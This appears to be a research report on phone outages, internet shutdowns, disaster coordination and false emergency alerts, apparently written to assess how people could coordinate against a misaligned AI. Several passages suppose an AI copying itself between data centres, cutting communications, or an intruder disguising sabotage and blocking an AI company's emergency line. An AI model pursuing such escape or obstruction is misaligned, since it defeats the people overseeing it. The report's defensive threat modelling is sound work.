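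AT&T removed the equipment in just under two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because all the phones tried to rejoin the network at once. 125 million registrations spread evenly over an hour would come to about 35,000 a second. If every phone tried within the same minute, the rate would be about two million a second, plus retries from phones that failed. The registration system could not keep up, so engineers had to cut off access to some overloaded systems and restart others.

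The outage also took down FirstNet, the network that AT&T runs for American police, fire and ambulance services. AT&T restored it first, after a little over two hours according to the FCC and about three according to FirstNet. The government's inspector general for the programme spoke to ten of the agencies that use it. Scott (2024), in *February 2024 FirstNet Authority's Nationwide Public Safety Broadband Network Outage*, reports that nine said neither AT&T nor FirstNet had contacted them about the outage. One sheriff's department hardly noticed it, because the routers in its cars switched automatically to a second carrier. A police department without that option used landlines and officers' own phones. Some officials had believed FirstNet would never go down. FirstNet had told Congress that it had its own core, but Scott questions how separate that core is.

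The largest carrier outage of 2026 so far seems to be Verizon's, on 14 January. T-Mobile also had a nationwide outage, on 27 July, but Agarwal (2026) describes thousands of people without a signal rather than millions in *T-Mobile says it has fixed the nationwide signal outage*. Verizon blamed a software issue and said it had no indication of a cyberattack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'*. Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) told Verizon that its public explanation was still insufficient.

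Verizon's outage lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of people, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). The website Downdetector received 2.3 million reports, but one customer can send several, and people on other networks can also send them when they can't reach a Verizon phone. Verizon offered credits to 1.5 million customers (Roytburg, 2026, *Verizon offers $20 account credits for 1.5 million customers*). The FCC asked the public whether 911 calls had failed but does not appear to have published an answer. It cited a news report of one Verizon customer who could not reach 911 and needed someone on another network to call.

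| Outage | Cause | People affected | Duration | Failed emergency calls | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, July 2022 | Deleted filter, which overloaded the core routers | Over 12 million customers | About 26 hours | Many, number withheld | Payments, hospitals and government services disrupted |
| Optus, November 2023 | A change the routers could not handle | Customers nationwide | 16 hours | About 2,500 people (weak source) | Loss of access to Triple Zero |
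| AT&T, February 2024 | Wrongly configured equipment | Over 125 million devices | At least 12 hours | Over 25,000 | First responders' network down for two to three hours |
| Optus, September 2025 | Mishandled firewall upgrade | Over 600 emergency callers at most | Almost 14 hours | About 450 to over 600 | Two to four deaths linked |
| Verizon, January 2026 | Software issue, no details | Millions | At least ten hours | At least one reported | Parts of the federal government affected |

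### Why a phone may not switch networks in an emergency

A phone that cannot register with its own carrier can usually still make an emergency call through any other carrier's mast in range. An iPhone in this state shows "SOS" in place of the signal bars. This fallback works well if the carrier's own masts stop transmitting. In the Rogers outage, however, the masts kept transmitting while the core network was down. Customers' phones could still detect a Rogers mast, so many of them did not search for another network, and their 9-1-1 calls failed.

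AT&T's customers had a similar problem, because phones in SOS mode could reach 911 if they had connected to another carrier's mast but not to one of AT&T's. A carrier could in principle move phones onto other networks by switching off its own masts, but to do that quickly it would need working management systems, which Rogers had lost access to.

Whether a call gets through during an outage also depends on the phone. Rogers said that some newer phones automatically look for another network when an emergency call fails. Some of its customers got through on its old 2G and 3G equipment, which could still connect calls when the core briefly recovered. Carriers are now closing those older networks, and some phones can make ordinary calls on 4G with one carrier but not with another. In Australia, Schott found that many phones were slow to switch networks and that callers understandably gave up,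 according to the World Socialist Web Site. TelSoc's *News and Events*, from an Australian telecommunications society, describes the reason so many phones failed to switch as unresolved.

Europe has the same difficulty even without an outage. In its *Letter to Vice President Henna Virkkunen concerning emergency call failures* (2025), EENA, an association that campaigns on emergency numbers, says a growing number of people in the EU cannot call 112, the European emergency number, when they travel, and that owners of certain phones cannot call it even at home. The European Commission had attributed the problem to poor compatibility, missing commercial agreements and a lack of technical support between phone makers and carriers. It expected the problem to ease as carriers signed more roaming agreements for 4G calls, but EENA says it hasn't. In June 2026, BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms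 regulators, urged carriers to assess the risks before closing both older networks.

### What changed afterwards

Rogers made the most thorough repairs. It limited the routing data its core routers accept. It also built a physically separate management network, bought backup links from other carriers for its operations centre, and gave its incident team phones that work on other networks. These last three changes give its engineers the out-of-band access they lacked in 2022, and would probably have saved many of the 14 hours. Rogers also began giving its mobile and fixed services separate cores, so that one mistake would no longer take down both.

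Canadian carriers have agreed to let each other's customers roam in an emergency. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test this under the conditions of its 2022 outage, when its masts were working but its core network was down. In July 2024 the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) recorded Rogers' confirmation that it had carried out all the recommended measures. Even if such an agreement worked perfectly, it would mainly help people call 9-1-1. A minister might still be unable to phone a colleague, because ordinary roaming usually depends on the failed carrier's core, as it did at Kyivstar.

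Other fixes were narrower. AT&T searched its network for equipment that lacked the same safeguard and made it impossible to start maintenance until a colleague had confirmed the required check. This prevents the same mistake but doesn't make the registration system faster. In Australia, the promise of real-time information about outages was of little use in September 2025 because Optus did not know it was having an outage. In Britain, nationwide failures at BT and Three in the summer of 2025 stopped some emergency calls. Capacity's *BT, Three investigated by Ofcom following UK-wide mobile outages* (2025) reported that Ofcom had opened investigations into both.

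Preparation outside the carriers seems to have received less attention. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Inaccessibility of emergency services number 112 on 24 June 2019* (2020) found that Dutch government bodies, emergency services and care organisations were not sufficiently prepared for the outage. After AT&T's outage, FirstNet's managers said backup plans were up to each state and territory.

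### How an attack would differ

In each of these outages, other carriers kept working, and most workarounds relied on them. An attack that disabled three national carriers at once would remove those workarounds, and no accidental outage has shown what would happen then.

The accidental outages also provide little evidence about collective decisions. Investigators counted devices and emergency calls, but nobody seems to have timed how long a cabinet or a hospital board took to agree on something. The Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* describes even the information on first responders as sparse. The closest to a measured case is the repair work at Rogers, where engineers had to solve a problem together without their usual phones and needed 14 hours. But they were also missing their logs, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to poor communication.

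Nobody was trying to obstruct the repair, either. Rogers' engineers were looking for an honest mistake in their own records. An intruder could have made the same change without recording it, altered the logs and deleted the saved settings. The new management network would help only if the intruder did not also have a login for it. At Optus in 2023, an attacker could have repeated the damaging change after each recovery, at least until engineers had reconfigured the routers.

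AT&T's outage of February 22, 2024 showed that service can stay down long after engineers remove the original fault. A misconfigured network element caused the network to enter protect mode, which disconnected all devices. Engineers rolled back the change in about two hours, but full recovery took at least twelve because the registration systems were overwhelmed by devices trying to reconnect. The FCC's report on the outage found that AT&T had not adequately reviewed or tested the change, and lacked sufficient controls to limit the effects of an error and speed recovery.

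Verizon's outage shows that outsiders may know little about what caused a failure. A carrier that blames a software issue is usually right, but an intruder would want the carrier's staff to think so too and spend the first hours looking for a bug. AT&T took 16 hours to say publicly that it did not think its outage was a cyberattack. During a real attack, other carriers might wait that long before checking their own systems, though a carrier can warn its competitors early, as Rogers did.

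The September 2025 failure at Optus is probably the one an attacker would most want to imitate. It blocked one kind of call while the rest of the network appeared to work normally. An intruder could do the same to the numbers that engineers use to report faults to each other, or to an AI company's emergency line. Optus took about 13 hours to notice, a delay that alone exceeds the 12 hours defenders had to spare in the earlier examples.

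## How people coordinate during shutdowns and blackouts

Most carrier outages end within a day or so, so people can often just wait. But governments have cut off whole countries for weeks, and storms have wrecked phone networks for months. People then have to organise some other way, and how well they manage depends a good deal on what they are trying to do.

### Kinds of shutdown

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut or restriction of internet access for a region or country, usually by a government. Iran has used every common kind, and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) gives examples. In the first days of the January 2026 shutdown, the authorities cut access to almost everything, including domestic websites. In September 2022 they switched off only mobile networks, and only at night, so homes and offices with fixed lines stayed online. They have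 also blocked particular apps, such as WhatsApp. In late December 2025 they slowed traffic in parts of Tehran and other cities, so phones showed a connection but apps would not load. Since then they have let approved users and services through while blocking the rest, a practice known as whitelisting.

Campaigners counted at least 313 shutdowns in 2025, the most on record (Access Now, *Rising and resisting in the darkness*, 2026). *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (Media Rights Agenda, 2026) reports that they occurred in 52 countries, compared with 304 shutdowns in 55 countries in 2024, and that conflict was the most common trigger. These totals are a poor guide to scale. India has many shutdowns, but almost all are regional, often covering a single district (Internet Society, 2026).

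### Egypt, Syria and India

In the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protests, Hosni Mubarak's government shut down Egypt's internet and mobile phones. The protests still spread, and by evening the police had lost control of much of Cairo and the government had sent in the army. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown helped scatter the protests, which made them harder to contain than one crowd in Tahrir Square.

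Hassanpour's argument rests partly on a model that Slee (2011) explains. In this model, people join a protest once enough of those around them have joined, and a few protest regardless. Suppose a student will go out if at least 40% of the people she hears from are protesting. Online she hears from ten people, and two of them (20%) are protesting, so she stays at home. After the network is cut, she hears only from four neighbours. If both protesters are among them, the share rises to 50% and she goes out. If both live in another town, it falls to zero and she stays at home. Cutting the network can therefore spread a protest or stop it, depending on which contacts people have left.

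Hassanpour also thought the cut drew in people who had been ignoring the unrest and forced others onto the streets to find out what was going on. But the evidence comes from one cut in one country. 28 January was also a Friday, and organisers had already called for mass protests after noon prayers, so the crowds would probably have grown even without the cut.

Gohdes (2015) argues in *Pulling the plug* that governments have reason to combine blackouts with larger attacks on armed opponents, who then find it harder to respond. She compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. Killings rose just before and during the outages, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF. Gohdes also estimated how many deaths had gone unrecorded, to test whether the government was hiding massacres. She found no systematic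 increase in unrecorded deaths on days without internet, so she thinks the blackouts were mainly a weapon against the opposition.

This does not prove that the blackouts worked, because Gohdes measured killings rather than how long rebel commanders took to organise a defence, and heavy fighting can also damage a network by accident. A later study of hers, described in Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, linked open internet access to more targeted killing and restricted access to more indiscriminate killing. A government that cuts the network apparently loses some of its ability to find particular people, which supports the view that working networks can be more useful to an attacker than broken ones.

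The political scientist Jan Rydzak compared shutdowns with daily protests across Indian states in 2016. Violent protests increased after shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful ones was unclear. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, because organizers have to agree on a route and a time and tell people to stay calm. But officials may order shutdowns when they already expect violence, and daily counts can't easily rule that out.

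### Iran in January 2026

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 over the collapse of the currency and soon turned against the government. On 8 January, internet traffic started to fall at about 8 p.m. local time and had almost stopped by 10:15 p.m. The authorities also cut phone lines and text messaging. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), outgoing international calls resumed on 13 January. Local phone service was working by 16 January, though text messaging was not, and domestic websites returned on about 18 January.

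The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, counted 178 protests in Iran on 8 January and none on 14 or 15 January, according to L’Orient Today's *In infographics documented protests in Iran drop from over 100 to zero* (2026). The shutdown exaggerated this drop. ISW relies heavily on videos, and it warned in a post quoted by the news agency ANI that the shutdown was keeping protesters from publishing them. But the protests did collapse, since only one came to light in the following two weeks, when people could phone abroad again.

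The communications cut alone did not stop the protests in Iran. ISW still recorded 116 protests in the day or so after it, 20 of them with more than 1,000 people. Security forces were killing protesters on a scale that Iran had not seen in decades. Middle East Eye (2026) reports that they had mostly used shotgun pellets in the big cities before the cut and switched to live ammunition afterwards. A human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January, and some estimates are two or three times as high. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, attributes the end of the protests to the killing.

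The biggest difference between Egypt, where protests spread, and Iran, where they collapsed, was force, since Egypt's army did not fire on the crowds in Cairo. Egyptians also had more ways left to communicate. Their landlines stayed on, while Iran cut landlines and its domestic network as well. *Egypt's Media Ecology in a Time of Revolution* describes how satellite television and word of mouth had carried news in Egypt alongside social media. What people knew beforehand does not explain the different outcomes, because protesters in both countries had dates to gather. The exiled Reza Pahlavi had called Iranians onto the streets on 8 and 9 January.

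An AI with no soldiers could cut communications but could not shoot protesters, so if it faced a crowd it might well get the same result as Egypt in 2011, where protests spread after the government shut down the internet. But a few hundred engineers and officials trying to shut down data centres differ from a crowd because they need exact instructions. A rumour that something is happening would not tell them which machines to switch off.

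### How Iran kept some people online

A government that cuts off everyone's internet also cuts off its own banks, ministries and supporters. Iran has spent years trying to avoid that. Nearly all of the country's international traffic passes through one state company, which can therefore filter it at a single gateway. A separate domestic network keeps local services running when the country is cut off from the global internet.

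In 2019 Iran withdrew many of its BGP routes, as Egypt had in 2011, which made the affected networks unreachable for everyone. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran kept the routes in place and filtered the traffic instead. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traced false DNS answers and protocol blocking to the border gateway. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, explains that when other networks still have routes to Iran, the gateway can discard most people's traffic but let a chosen user's messages through in both directions.

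The second shutdown of 2026 began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, and lasted 88 days. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell to about 1% of normal, while 80–88% of the country's address blocks remained in the world's routing tables. Many of the machines still visible belonged to the mobile carriers' core networks and the state backbone. Others belonged to companies that connected through foreign networks and so were never behind the gateway. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the domestic network kept running this time.

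During Iran's internet blackout, senior officials and state media figures had "white" SIM cards with unfiltered access. In March a government spokesperson said that this access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further" (Madory, 2026, *Iran's Internet Blackout*). Carriers later sold a service called Pro Internet to selected companies and professionals. Dawn's *After months of blackout, Iran gives internet to select few* (2026) describes a technology worker who bought it because they needed to keep earning an income. Everyone else could buy access on the black market, where a gigabyte cost up to 40 or 50 times the pre-war price, according to *The price of access*.

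The shutdown cost an estimated $30–40 million a day in direct losses, according to a member of Iran's chamber of commerce quoted in OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). About 10 million people had jobs that needed the internet. Madory suggests that each exception to the shutdown eased the pressure on the government to end it, which may have helped it last so long. Some people with access shared it with others, and Madory describes a crackdown on them in *Internet and Airstrikes*.

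Service began to return on 26 May, when 91.6% of the web requests that Cloudflare (2026) saw from Iran came from Tehran. According to Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026), network capacity was widely reported to have recovered to 86%, but traffic between Iran and the outside world was much lower. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026) shows that traffic rose for a while in June and then fell back.

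| When | Iran's traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Down about 90% | Aceto and colleagues |
| From 8 January 2026 | Near zero | Madory |
| Late January | About 25% of the level before the shutdown | Aceto and colleagues |
| From 28 February | Well under 1% of previous levels | Cloudflare |
| 26 May | 40% of the year's peak | Cloudflare |
| 28 May | About 60% of the level before January's shutdown | Filterwatch |
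| After the May restoration | Up to 90% of the level before the shutdown, then about 59% | Cloudflare |

Internet scans, a common measurement, seemed to detect 3.6 times as many Iranian machines after each shutdown as before the first. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka worked out that equipment at the gateway was responding to scans of addresses that mostly had no machine behind them.

### Blackouts with nobody to fear

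People in Iran had to hide what they were doing, so accidents and disasters give a better idea of how people organise when the only obstacle is the missing network.

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Phones worked at first because many mobile masts had batteries, but they stopped during the afternoon. Within about five hours, internet traffic had fallen by roughly 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal. People gathered around car radios and battery-powered radios for news, and bystanders directed traffic at junctions. Both governments held emergency meetings the same day. Most homes had power again by the next morning, so the blackout shows only how people improvised for an afternoon and a night.

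Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017 and put about 95% of the island's mobile masts out of action. Neighbours cleared roads and cooked for each other, and volunteers with amateur radios sent lists of survivors to the mainland. But two days after the storm, the island's government could not contact about half of its 78 municipalities, and some mayors travelled to the capital to say what their towns needed. Researchers later estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than expected had died by the following February. The loss of electricity, roads and medical care also contributed, so nobody can say how many of these deaths working phones would have prevented.

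Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, concluded that mass panic is rare. People flee danger, but usually with their families and often while helping strangers. Panic, in the sense of a blind rush, happens mainly when people think the last way out is about to close. People in the bombed cities Lawson discusses behaved in much the same way.

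Quarantelli's colleague Russell Dynes sorted the groups that respond to disasters by whether their structure and their tasks are new. A fire brigade putting out fires keeps its existing structure and tasks. A charity that takes in hundreds of volunteers to do its usual work has a new structure, while a building firm that uses its usual crews to search for survivors has a new task. Some groups are entirely new, such as neighbours who set up a kitchen. These groups can start quickly because their members are in the same place and can see what needs doing.

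On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from Manhattan in about nine hours, without a prior plan. Some crews had already started when the Coast Guard called for all available boats by marine radio. They knew the harbour, they could see the crowds at the water's edge, and their radios worked. If a misaligned AI were copying itself between data centres, people outside the buildings would see no comparable signs of an emergency and would have no way to know that one was happening.

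### Radios, couriers and mesh apps

The substitutes people use when networks fail differ enormously in how far they reach and how much they carry.

| Channel | Distance | What it carries | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave broadcast | Thousands of kilometres | Speech, one way | Anyone with a cheap radio |
| Satellite television files | A whole country | Files, one way | About 3 million in Iran in 2025 |
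| Amateur radio | From a town to another continent | One speaker at a time on a channel | Trained operators, and people nearby |
| Courier | As far as somebody can travel | Many gigabytes, hours late | Few |
| Mesh app | A few hundred metres, more if people move | Mostly short texts | 72,000 downloads of one Iranian app in three days |
| Meeting place | Walking or driving distance | Long discussions | Dozens at a time |

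During Iran's second shutdown, the Dutch non-profit Radio Zamaneh broadcast the news in Persian by shortwave every night at 11 p.m. *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout* (Barfield, 2026) also describes Toosheh, a service that hides files in a satellite television channel. Viewers record the channel onto a USB stick, decode the recording on a phone or computer, and pass copies to other households. The authorities cannot trace who is watching, but nobody can reply over Toosheh or shortwave.

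Replies were much harder to arrange. Psiphon, a tool for getting round censorship, fell from as many as 6 million daily users in Iran to under 100,000, because it needs some internet connection to work. Families could sometimes phone abroad, on cards that ran out after eight minutes instead of the promised 60, and they avoided politics in case somebody was listening. Journalists also went back to calls, texts and meeting in person, according to CPJ's *How Middle East journalists report during internet blackouts* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes a man who used two phones to sell connections. Customers abroad called one by WhatsApp on the Turkish network, and he put them through to Iran on the other. At ten minutes a call, he could connect six families an hour. Smuggled Starlink terminals helped a small minority.

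Couriers can carry large amounts of data during a shutdown. In January, somebody travelled about 600 miles to upload a video of the protests. At 60 miles an hour, that trip takes ten hours, and carrying a 64-gigabyte memory stick for that long would move data at an average of about 14 megabits per second, faster than many home connections. But couriers are a poor substitute for a phone because a question and its answer would take 20 hours.

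Mesh apps pass a message from phone to phone by Bluetooth, without mobile masts or the internet. Bitchat, the best known, relays a message up to seven times, which covers about 350 metres if the phones are 50 metres apart. Iranians downloaded Noghteha, a local version of Bitchat, more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January.

Whether a mesh holds together depends on how many other phones are in range of each one. If *ρ* is the number of phones per square kilometre and *r* is the range in kilometres, the average is

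*ρ* × π × *r*².

Phones running a mesh app, which relays messages from one phone to the next, form one large connected network when scattered at random only if each has, on average, more than about 4.5 others within range. If all 72,000 downloads of the app were in Tehran, which covers about 730 square kilometres, and everybody had it open, there would be about 100 phones per square kilometre. With a range of 50 metres, each phone would have an average of 0.8 others within reach, and most messages would reach few or no other phones until somebody carried a phone across town. If 10,000 people gathered in a square 200 metres across, with the app running on one phone in 50, each of those phones would have about 39 others in range, and messages would cross the square easily. A mesh is therefore useful inside a crowd, where people can also communicate by voice, but nearly useless between cities.

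Researchers also found serious security flaws in Bitchat in 2025. Noghteha's code is secret, and neither app has had an independent audit, so users could not be sure who was reading their messages. Officials in Uganda said they had blocked Bitchat's Bluetooth signals during the January 2026 election, but they gave no technical details and nobody has confirmed their claim.

### Local help and distant decisions

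People can rescue a neighbour with little information, and they can see most of what they need to know. Protest is harder to organise, but a crowd can still form if people already know which square to go to and when. But people in small towns may not learn that anyone else is protesting, according to a journalist quoted in Reuters Institute's *How to cover a country cut out from the Internet*. Stopping a misaligned AI would be harder still, because the people with the evidence, those with the authority to act and those with the machines might be in three different countries.

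Distance matters most when a decision takes several rounds of discussion. Suppose a minister in London and an engineer in Leeds, four hours apart by road, need three questions and answers to agree on what to do. By courier that takes 24 hours, which is too long if they have only 12. If the engineer drives to London, they can settle it in four hours plus a short conversation. Meeting in person is a decent substitute inside a country the size of Britain, as long as everybody knows where to go, and agreeing on a meeting place in advance costs almost nothing and needs no equipment.

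Meeting in person works much less well for the forty sites in a dozen countries, because their staff cannot all drive to one room and flights depend on networks too. A shortwave broadcast could reach most of them within seconds, but they could not answer it, and staff who had never expected an order by radio would have good reason to ignore one. Before the phones failed, somebody would have to tell them which frequency to listen to and how to recognise a genuine order.

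## False emergency alerts and hijacked broadcasts

Data centre staff who hear a shutdown order on the radio must decide whether to believe it, as must anyone who gets an emergency alert on their phone. An attacker who can send convincing false messages may therefore delay a response without cutting off anyone's communications. How hard this is depends partly on where alert systems verify the sender.

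### How an alert reaches phones, radio and television

In the United States, more than 2,000 federal, state, local and tribal bodies can send alerts through a gateway called IPAWS, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), the gateway requires a digital signature from the sender, adds its own, and passes the alert to carriers and broadcasters. A valid signature proves that the alert came from an authorised account, but not that the right person was using the account or that the threat is real.

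Carriers generally send emergency alerts by cell broadcast, in which each mast transmits one message to every phone in range. This works even when the network is too busy for calls. But phones do not check the alert for a signature, so they will display any correctly formatted alert from a mast they are listening to.

Radio and television stations collect signed alerts from the gateway over the internet. They must reject an alert with an invalid signature, but the rules still let them air one with no signature. Stations also monitor each other's broadcasts. When a station's equipment detects the right audio codes for its area, it relays the alert, and the next station picks it up. The codes give the type of emergency and the place but don't prove who sent them. In October 2014 a syndicated radio show played a recording of genuine national alert codes, and equipment in several states relayed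 it. The FCC fined the show's owner, iHeart, $1 million.

The FCC has proposed that stations reject unsigned internet alerts, and has asked whether audio alerts should be signed too. A signature sent as sound could add 8.6 seconds at each station, or 43 seconds over a chain of five. Stations would also need the internet to renew the certificates they use to check signatures, so a long outage could make them reject genuine alerts. This dependence would be a drawback because the main reason to keep the older audio system, which includes hardened stations, is that it works without the internet.

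### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The best-known false alert resulted from a drill, not a break-in. At 8:05 a.m. on a Saturday, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency began an unannounced missile drill by phoning the officers on the next shift. According to MPR News (2018), the script mistakenly included the words "This is not a drill". One officer believed it, and at 8:07 phones across the state displayed: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* notes that the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert.

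The American military command in the Pacific quickly established that there was no missile, but the agency took 13 minutes to say so on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters' alert equipment, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency had reached all the major broadcast stations by 8:22, an official said in WEIS Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real* (2018), but that helped only people who were watching or listening.

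The agency had no correction ready, and its staff were unsure whether they needed FEMA's approval to send one. The governor knew within two minutes that the alert was false but could not remember his Twitter password. The alert also caused further delay. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes a state review that found key officials could not reach each other because the mobile networks were saturated. Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's few staff, and many 911 calls did not connect. The false alert had some of the same effects as an outage, although every carrier's equipment was working.

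Studies of what people wrote during Hawaii's false missile alert describe fear and attempts to verify the alert, more than the "widespread panic" an FCC official reported to senators (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with tweets from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people were mostly trying to find out whether the alert was real, passing it on and expressing fear. Afterwards, many were angry, said they hadn't known what to do, or no longer trusted the authorities. The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver found that anxious language on Twitter kept rising until the correction, and that some users took more than a day to calm down. Tweets don't reliably show how many people took shelter, but they suggest that many spent the first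 minutes looking for a second source.

### Fake masts

An attacker can send a false phone alert without going through the gateway. In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Lee and colleagues used commercially available radio hardware and modified open-source software to demonstrate the first practical spoofing of the Presidential Alert, a category that Americans could not turn off. They also simulated an attack on a 50,000-seat stadium, which reached nearly every phone with a 90% success rate, according to Engadget's *FEMA's presidential alerts are an easy target for spoofing attacks*.

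Lee and colleagues suggested two defences, according to Help Net Security's *Emergency Presidential Alerts can be spoofed, researchers warn*. Authorities could sign alerts so that phones can verify them, or phones could ignore alerts from masts that don't behave like a carrier's. Neither is a finished solution, and both need carriers, governments and phone makers to cooperate.

Progress since then has been slow. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, published a study of fake masts in 2023 with several candidate solutions, but according to the FCC it has published no update since. In June 2026 the FCC declined to make carriers protect phones from fake masts. It knew of no successful attack on American phone alerts using one, and an industry group doubted that such an attack had a realistic chance. The group seems too confident, since criminals already use fake masts to send fraudulent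 texts, and a British court jailed a man for doing so in London in 2025. But a fake mast has a short range, and covering a country would take a great many masts and people to place them, so the technique is better suited to targeting a crowd or a government district.

### Hijacked radio and the loss of CodeRED

Broadcasters have been an easier target. In 2013, viewers in several states saw an official-looking alert that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves", as the FCC's chairman recalled in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026). In another case, intruders sent cable subscribers in one county a false warning of a radiological hazard.

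On 23 November 2025, hijackers replaced a Houston sports station's live commentary on an American football game with racist audio. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that a power cut had damaged the station's transmission equipment the day before. Hijackers had got into stations elsewhere in Texas and in Virginia through poorly secured devices that carry sound from the studio to the transmitter, and some broadcasts included alert tones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*, some stations found out only when listeners complained. The FCC's warning to broadcasters followed on 26 November, by the account of Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Best Practices for Defending Against Ransomware Attacks* (2026). (The FCC's later order gives 23 November, the day of the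 Houston hijack, which is probably a slip.)

The attacks continued into 2026, and in June the FCC moved from advice to binding rules. Stations must now replace default passwords with ones of at least 15 characters, install security updates promptly and put the equipment behind a firewall. Most of the known hijacks are explained by the lack of these precautions. The FCC estimated that the rules would cost about 25,800 broadcasters and cable operators no more than $26 million a year in total.

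Another attack that November stopped genuine alerts by disabling CodeRED, a commercial service that many American counties and cities used to warn residents. A criminal group said it broke in on 1 November and encrypted the company's files on 10 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. Local governments in 15 states issued notices about the attack. The replacement service relied on backups from March, so some residents' accounts were missing.

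The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) explains that IPAWS also disconnected authorities that used CodeRED to write alerts, as a precaution. Some counties therefore lost the ability to send alerts to mobile phones through IPAWS, as well as their own subscriber lists. Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) told residents of the Minnesota county to check Facebook and the county website instead, neither of which will wake anyone at night.

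### Wartime hijacks, and Brazil and Ukraine in 2026

Wartime hijackers have tried to get whole populations to act. In March 2022 a false surrender message ran across the screen of the television channel Ukraine 24, while a fake video of President Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their arms circulated online. Ukrainian military intelligence had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying the surrender. In June 2023, stations in Russian regions near Ukraine played a fake address in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law and told residents to evacuate. During the June 2025 war with Israel, hijackers interrupted Iranian state television with calls to protest. No surrender, evacuation or uprising followed on the scale these messages called for.

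The largest false alert of 2026 was in Brazil. In the early hours of 20 June, somebody with unauthorised access to the national civil defence platform sent ten alerts, and the ministry switched the platform off at 1:30 a.m. (Haas, *O que a investigação já sabe sobre os 10 alertas*, 2026). Brasil 247's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil alcançou cerca de 30 milhões de pessoas* (2026) puts the reach at about 30 million people in seven states and the federal district. People in Belo Horizonte received an alert about an alien attack and people in São Paulo received one about misanthropy (Jornal de Brasília, *Ataque alienígena em BH, misantropia em SP*, 2026), both much easier to dismiss than a false warning about a burst dam would have been.

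The FCC's June rules cover broadcasters, not phone alerts, so IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Phone Alert Hoax Exposes Emergency System Hack* (2026) was wrong to say that the FCC was about to vote on a fix for the same flaw. Signed alerts might not have helped in Brazil either, because the messages came from the genuine platform.

Late on 1 November 2026, Ukraine's official Air Alert app, which millions of people use for missile and drone warnings, sent false warnings of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting in Kyiv. Antoniuk (2026), reporting from the city in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, says the app's familiar voice delivered them. i24NEWS's *False Alert* (2026) counts 122 alerts in under ten minutes. Less than 15 minutes after the alerts began, the air force told people to disregard them. The developers suspended the app.

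False alerts appeared on a Russian emergency app within hours. i24NEWS infers from the speed that the attackers already had access and were holding it in reserve. That is plausible, though nobody has established who carried out either attack.

Ukraine corrected its false alert faster than Hawaii had, and a separate organisation issued the correction through a channel the hackers did not control. Officials said other warning systems kept working, according to Open Magazine's *Ukraine Alert App Hacked, Sends False Nuclear Warnings*. But Ukraine and Brazil both had to turn off a real warning system to stop the false warnings, so an attacker may be able to use a hoax to force a warning system offline.

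### Obeying false messages and ignoring true ones

People who obey a false alert may get hurt, block roads or leave their posts. Known cases suggest that this harm is usually brief if a trusted channel still works. An attacker who had also disabled the other channels could keep people, including the engineers needed for a response, sheltering for much longer than 38 minutes.

False alerts could do longer-lasting harm if they make people stop believing real ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado casualties with the share of local warnings that had proved false. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto later surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether they took shelter.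 Israelis ignored many true sirens in spring 2025, but according to i24NEWS they did so because air defences almost always intercepted the missiles, which suggests complacency about the danger rather than distrust of the alerts.

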